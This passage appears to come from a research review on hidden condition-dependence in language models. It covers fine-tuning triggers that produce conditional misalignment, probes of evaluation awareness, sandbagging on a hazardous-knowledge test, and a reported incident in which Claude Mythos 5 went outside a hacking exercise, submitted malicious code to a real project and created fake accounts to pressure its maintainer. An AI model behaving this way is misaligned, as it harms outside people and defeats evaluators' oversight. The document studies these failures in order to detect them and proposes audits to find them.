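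Post-training can also improve the readout. Laubrock gave the models negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes on all six base models reached the highest measurable d′, 4.54, but the models' answers varied much more.

| Model | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
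| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The two Gemma base models rarely gave either of the expected answers, so their scores are less reliable. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. In Apertus, the representations after the statement accounted for 96% of the improvement at layer 10. In OLMo 2, the statement's own representations accounted for 82% at layer 12, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represents a negated statement as well as how it reads one.

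Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of these statements but failed to use it. The probes don't fully establish that because, as in Haller and colleagues' test of negation, all the statements contain "not", so a probe only needs to detect whether the city and country belong together. Laubrock's own check suggests that the base models did represent whether they belong together. A probe trained on statements without "not" ordered the negated ones wrongly in both base models (−1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus), and correctly after fine-tuning (0.69 and 3.05). The authorship task is better evidence of misreading.

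The prompt's format also affected these results. On the chat messages, the OLMo 2 base model answered "AI" for 89% of texts when the two options were in one order and 0% when they were reversed. Moving the question in front of the text changed the measured effect of post-training by 0.30 on average, while the effect itself averaged 0.43 in size. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three wordings of the prompt.

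Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles. The d′ of its answers rose to 4.28 on new articles from the same sources and 2.18 on the separate newspaper collection, but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages. With random labels, the three values were 0.13, −0.06 and −0.21. Some features that mark AI-written news apparently mark human-written chat, which would explain why a readout trained on news did worse than guessing on chat.

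Larger models may rank the texts better. In a pilot test on the chat messages, Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, although it called at most 16% of the messages AI-written. The ratings of the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.34.

### Speech findings that reappear and those still untested

The gap between what a model represents and what it outputs is the speech finding with the clearest counterpart in text. The answers about authorship resemble the text Whisper invents for clips without speech. For paraphrases, as for noise in pauses, the amount of drift in the representations also doesn't reliably predict the effect.

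The evidence that unfamiliar conditions erase content is weaker. Haller and colleagues' retrained probes suggest erasure, but they covered one layer per model and one token per statement, whereas Uselis and Oh tested corrupted images layer by layer.

None of these studies tests whether wording affects a language model's representations less in deeper layers, as the speaker's voice and background noise do in many speech recognisers. One could test this with Tanvir and Zhong's sentences by dividing the average distance between paraphrases at each layer by the average distance between sentences with different meanings, and checking whether the ratio falls with depth. The studies don't show whether wording and truth occupy orthogonal subspaces. They also don't show whether training on varied wording would make the representation of truth more robust to changes in wording, as mixed training made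 Yu and colleagues' recogniser more robust to telephone audio.

It is also unknown where in the model irrelevant context begins to affect the pronoun choice. Kumar and colleagues' two versions of the preceding sentence differ only in a pronoun, so their tokens should line up almost perfectly, which suits activation patching. Copying the mechanic's representations from one version into the other, layer by layer, would show whether the customer's gender has already altered them or whether the model uses it only when it fills in the missing pronoun.

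## Hidden condition-dependence in language models

Kumar and colleagues found that an irrelevant sentence can change a model's choice of pronoun, an effect they would have missed if they had tested only isolated sentences. Condition-dependence is *hidden* when a model's rate of bad behaviour, r(c), is close to zero under every condition c that its evaluators tested but much higher under some condition they did not test.

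### Misalignment behind a trigger

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also lied and gave dangerous advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three ways to prevent it:

- diluting the bad training data with ordinary data
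- fine-tuning on ordinary data afterwards
- *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour look expected or acceptable.

Their ordinary evaluation consisted of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with 100 answers to each. They then changed the questions or the instructions around them to resemble the training data.

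In one experiment, researchers generated recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and it did as well as before on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. When a prompt about being bored on a road trip was changed to a fishing trip, the rate was 8.7%. Neither prompt asks for a recipe, so the model had learned something broader than poisoning fish dishes.

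The table shows this result and results for diluted data, later fine-tuning and a dataset in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. The "Python" context is an instruction to write the answer as text inside a Python program.

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Added context | Misaligned answers, added context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | Sea or fishing | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
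| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | Python | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | Python | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Near 0% | Python | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Near 0% | Teaching | 7.1% |

Diluting the insecure code with other data hid the problem most completely. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the ordinary questions, but 25.0% of the time in the Python context. Fine-tuning on ordinary chats afterwards worked much better. A rate of 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400, although two of the eight questions accounted for much of it. The effect also varies between models. GPT-4o trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time in the teaching context.

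Inoculation prompting produced the least predictable triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". After training, the harmless instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" drew misaligned answers from this model, but not from the original model or one trained on secure code.

In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all with an unusual formatting instruction. Models trained on these data gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that formatting. Adding the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training largely prevented this in nine of ten runs. But when the test included the same prompt, those models gave the name almost every time. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect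 on some of these models and raised the rate to 90% in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only instructions very close to it restored the persona.

A toy model shows why ordinary data may fail to remove a trigger. Let t be 1 if the prompt resembles the bad training data and 0 otherwise, and let the probability of a misaligned answer be σ(b + at), where σ is the sigmoid. Suppose training on bad data leaves b = 0 and a = 3, which gives probabilities of 50% without the trigger and 95% with it. Ordinary chats have t = 0, and the gradient for a is

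∂L/∂a = (∂L/∂s) × t = 0, where s = b + at.

Training on ordinary chats therefore lowers b but never changes a. At b = −4, the probability of the behaviour is 1.8% without the trigger and 27% with it, so the model looks fairly safe without the trigger. With more ordinary data, b falls to −8 and the probabilities to 0.03% and 0.7%. The behaviour is now rare even with the trigger, but its odds are still about 20 times higher than without it. Dubiński and colleagues similarly propose that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that the three interventions mainly reduce the general ones. They did not look for these two components inside the networks.

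Their experiments are small and use deliberately bad data. The effect seems to be reduced by two features of real training, which are training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, and including written reasoning in the training data. GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong trivia answers under an inoculation prompt. When that prompt was repeated later, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if the training answers came from another model, and 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. Including written reasoning lowered the rate of misaligned answers in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 6.3% to 3.1%.

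The problem also appears in more realistic training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

It is especially hard for evaluators to vary whether a model is being tested, because any safety evaluation is itself a test. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use could behave well only in tests. Researchers call the ability to tell the difference *evaluation awareness*, a term that does not imply consciousness.

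Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests to it that it is. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, avoided this by probing the representations of Llama 3.3 70B. For each of the model's 80 layers, they subtracted the average representation of deployment contexts from that of test contexts. The difference is a direction, and they scored each prompt by taking the dot product of its representations with that direction.

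The two best probes, at layers 24 and 23, separated test prompts from deployment prompts with AUROCs of 0.829 and 0.816. Classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its number of special characters scored below 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best layers on the same prompts, so the probes' scores are somewhat inflated. They then applied one probe to four collections of prompts designed to study deception, and it labelled 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as test-like. If the labels are right, the model can easily recognise many deception tests.

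Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models with up to 32 billion weights and probed 35 of them. The signal was typically strongest near the middle of the network, at a median relative depth of 0.46, where 0 is the first layer and 1 the last. In the larger Llama that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the best layers were at a relative depth of about 0.3.

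When Nayan and colleagues asked the models to classify transcripts as tests or real use, 24 of the 37 did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while ten times as many weights raised it by only about 0.07. Models with stronger probe signals were not better at this task (rank correlation −0.11), so a probe's success poorly predicted the model's own answers, as in Laubrock's authorship experiments.

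### Format as a confound

Benchmarks often use multiple-choice questions or word problems in a fixed layout, whereas people write to chatbots in free form. A probe can therefore separate test prompts from ordinary requests perfectly by detecting the layout.

Devbunova (2026, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*) tested this with four groups of prompts that combine two purposes with two formats. The standard probe was trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, as in much earlier work. The paired probe was trained on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation" at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

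| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Deployment | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten user requests as "evaluation", although they came from ordinary use. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe responded to structure rather than style. Results were similar at every layer tested. High accuracy on benchmark questions and ordinary chats is therefore very weak evidence that a model represents the purpose of a prompt.

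A representation with two numbers shows why the standard design can't separate the two explanations. Suppose the first number is +1 for evaluation and −1 for deployment, and the second is +1 for benchmark format and −1 for free-form. A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ gives benchmark questions, at (1, 1), a score of w₁ + w₂ and ordinary requests, at (−1, −1), a score of −(w₁ + w₂). Any weights with a positive sum classify both groups correctly, including (0, 1), which gives purpose no weight. A deployment request rewritten in benchmark format is at (−1, 1) and scores w₂ − w₁, so the probe gets it wrong whenever w₂ is larger than w₁. Classifying all four combinations of purpose and format correctly requires w₁ > |w₂|, so a probe trained to do this must rely mainly on purpose.

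In the paired design, a user's request is rewritten as a benchmark question, which changes the format (the nuisance condition) but keeps the purpose (the content that the probe should detect). This stops the probe from using the format to identify the purpose, just as recording the same words with and without street noise stops a probe from using the noise to identify the word.

However, only the deployment half of Devbunova's data is paired in this way. The free-form evaluation prompts are opening lines from a separate collection of dialogues, not rewritten benchmark questions. There is little in the first line of a conversation to indicate that it belongs to a test, yet the paired probe labelled 100% of these lines "evaluation". It may have learned to recognise the collections the prompts came from, which would also work on the test prompts because they came from the same collections as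 the training prompts. The probe labelled none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks "evaluation", which is consistent with this explanation, although those prompts may instead resemble real harmful requests. The 7.2% result shows that training on rewritten requests fixes the error on that kind of request, but it is not strong evidence that the probe detects purpose. A stricter test would also rewrite the benchmark questions as casual requests, and would test the probe on whole collections left out of training.

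Nayan and colleagues used the same four groups to test the models' own judgement, and the best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508, so its earlier score seems to have depended largely on format. They also paraphrased another set of test and deployment prompts. A probe trained on the originals still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the paraphrases, even where Gemma's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. This rules out exact wording, but the probe could be detecting the subject matter, because a paraphrased exam question still covers exam material.

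### From representation to behaviour

Even a probe that perfectly detected evaluation would not show that a model behaves differently in tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what six open models represent with what they write. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the framing suggested a real user or an evaluator. In every model, the probe at the best layer distinguished honesty-test prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. The pairs used to build the probes control for format, but the honesty-test prompts and real chats still differ in topic, style and length.

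They then sampled 3,000 answers from each model to prompts from the honesty test. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored each answer from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its answer strategically because of the test). At least 93.9% of every model's answers scored 0. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and GPT-5.4's never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six models it was no higher than a random direction could produce.

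The rarity of nonzero scores limits how high this correlation can be. If a share p of answers have nonzero scores and the probe ranks all of them above the rest, the correlation is about

√[3p(1 − p)].

For the model that mentioned tests most often, p is 0.061 and the maximum correlation is about 0.41. For the model that mentioned them least, p is 0.0017 and the maximum is only 0.07. We can therefore learn little from the low correlations in models that hardly ever mention tests, though the first model could have shown a much stronger one than it did.

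Heidari and colleagues next added the probe's direction to the representations while the models wrote. Moving the representations towards "evaluator" raised the average score by about 0.2 to 1.5 points in three of the four models tested. The fourth responded irregularly and sometimes wrote nothing. The direction can therefore affect what a model writes, but because it comes from prompts that mention evaluators, adding it may only make the model more likely to write about evaluators. The experiment did not test whether the models became more or less harmful.

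In the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released versions from several training stages, the base model already separated the two kinds of prompt. Supervised fine-tuning strengthened the separation, and the direction separating the prompts hardly changed in later stages (cosine similarity of at least 0.998).

Nayan and colleagues measured harmful behaviour by moving the representations of Llama 3.1 8B along a similar direction at three layers while it responded to 200 harmful requests. The share of requests it complied with changed by 7.5 percentage points, or 15 requests, while random directions had no such effect. The model complied with more requests when they moved its representations towards "evaluation" and fewer when they moved them towards "deployment". This is surprising because the usual worry is that a model behaves well only in tests.

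Averaged over 35 models, compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% for the original prompts to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and to 13.2% when it announced that a grader would assess the answer. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B. These results don't fit a simple division between testing and deployment. The models may be responding more to how serious the request sounds than to whether it is a test.

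Nguyen and colleagues also found that adding text had more effect than steering along the probe's direction. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas a statement that the model was in deployment recovered 83%.

### When stating the condition does not help

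In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no resulting harm.

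The institute then replayed the scenario in simulations, where it could vary what the model was told. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in the full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

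If the attacks depended on treating the target as simulated, a convincing statement that it was real should have reduced them. Either the statement didn't convince the model, or the model would have attacked anyway. We can't tell which from the attack rate alone. The answers to direct questions suggest that the model had the relevant information but that this information did not control its action, much as Whisper can output words for a clip that its decoder represents as non-speech. But a direct question draws the model's attention to harm, so its answer does not prove that it took the harm into account while attacking.

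The replays show that a paired test must vary the condition itself, and that using a sentence to describe the condition might not vary it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from recognizing the test. This confound makes evaluation awareness important, because only better training gives a reason to expect the improvement to carry over to real use.

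A statement about the condition can also be false. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which evaluators told Claude models that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A model that acts less carefully in simulations would be dangerous in that situation even if it treated everything it was told as true.

### Layer-wise anomaly detection

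All these tests require someone to choose a condition beforehand. Anomaly detection instead looks for inputs that the network processes unusually, whatever the cause. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) measure how much an input's representation changes from each layer to the next. They compare these changes with those for 200 ordinary examples, combine the results from all layers into one score, and block the input if the score is too high.

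The detector was tested on four models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using planted triggers, prompts designed to defeat safety training, and instructions hidden in documents. It caught most of these attacks. The best layer for detection depended on the kind of attack and the model, which is a good reason to monitor all layers.

Its main weakness is false alarms. In the tests with planted triggers, it blocked 12% to 16% of harmless inputs. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests contain a hidden trigger, and a detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 14% of the rest. It will raise about 1,400 false alarms and 10 correct ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be correct. The ordinary examples must also come from the kind of work the model will do, because a general set of instructions did not transfer to email or questions about code.

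The method has not been tested on conditional misalignment, where the triggers can look ordinary. A question about a fishing trip may cause no unusual change between layers until the model starts to write a harmful answer, but the detector makes its decision before the first word. If the 200 ordinary examples include questions about fishing, the detector also learns to treat their effect as normal. In two of the 56 combinations of model, task and attack, the model already misbehaved on ordinary inputs, and the detector missed about 77% of the triggered inputs.

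An unusual input also does not necessarily harm performance, just as noise in the pauses of a recording can cause large drift but few errors. Anomaly detection is therefore better for finding conditions to test than for judging whether they are harmful. If many flagged requests share a format or topic, evaluators can test that feature directly.

### A paired-input audit

A paired-input audit tests whether a chosen condition changes a model's behaviour. It combines the control used in speech experiments, which present the same words under two conditions, with the checks that the studies of language models have shown to be necessary.

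1. *Choose the behaviour and how to score it.* The scoring method can decide the result. Nayan and colleagues found 21 significant effects among 140 comparisons when a language model judged the answers, but only one when they searched for keywords.
2. *List the conditions to vary.* Good candidates include features of the fine-tuning data, the instructions used in training, prompt formats, signs of a test, and whatever an anomaly detector flags repeatedly.
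3. *Write the pairs.* Each pair should contain the same request with and without the condition, and a person should check that the right answer has not changed. Where two conditions usually occur together, such as test purpose and benchmark format, the audit needs all four combinations.
4. *Measure the background variation.* Running identical prompts twice shows how much the results change by chance. In Nayan and colleagues' control with harmless prompts, the average difference was 0.14 percentage points.
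5. *Count the changes in both directions.* Let m be the number of requests with a harmful answer only when the condition is present, and k the number with a harmful answer only when it is absent. McNemar's test uses (m − k)² / (m + k), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.
6. *Run the same pairs on a comparison model*, such as the model before fine-tuning. If only the fine-tuned model responds to the condition, fine-tuning probably caused the dependence.
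7. *Look inside the network.* Train a probe for the condition on some pairs and test it on new requests in new formats. Then copy the component it finds from one run of a pair into the other, and check whether the behaviour changes more than it does with random directions.

If 12 of 200 requests get a harmful answer only with the condition and 2 only without it, the statistic is 10²/14, or about 7.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 10 changes in each direction, the overall rate of harm would stay the same and the statistic would be 0, even though the condition may have altered 20 answers. The identical prompts from step 4 show how many such changes to expect by chance. Testing 50 conditions at the 5% level will also produce two or three significant results by chance, so any positive result needs confirmation on new requests.

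Step 7 helps explain a dependence, but it can't replace the behavioural test. A language model represents the topic and format of almost any prompt, so finding the condition in its representations doesn't show that its behaviour depends on the condition. Failing to find it is only weak evidence of independence, because a linear probe can miss information that later layers use.

Once evaluators have the right condition, they need few prompts to find misalignment. If each answer is misaligned with probability r, the chance of at least one misaligned answer in n is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The fishing-trip question has r = 0.087, so 33 answers give a 95% chance. The model trained on 10,000 ordinary chats after the insecure code has r = 0.0041 in the Python context, so the same chance requires about 730 answers.

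Evaluators who don't know the right condition need an impractical number of samples. If the fishing trigger appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary requests, they need about 345,000 answers to randomly sampled requests for the same 95% chance. A systematic search is also difficult, because a trigger may be a combination of features. Twenty features that can each be present or absent form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in total.

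Knowing the training data narrows the search, and Dubiński and colleagues point to SURF, a tool that uses the structure of post-training data to look for unintended behaviour. But outside evaluators rarely have that data, and even those who do can overlook a trigger. Few people would think to test whether the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" causes the behaviour it forbids, because it looks like a safeguard.
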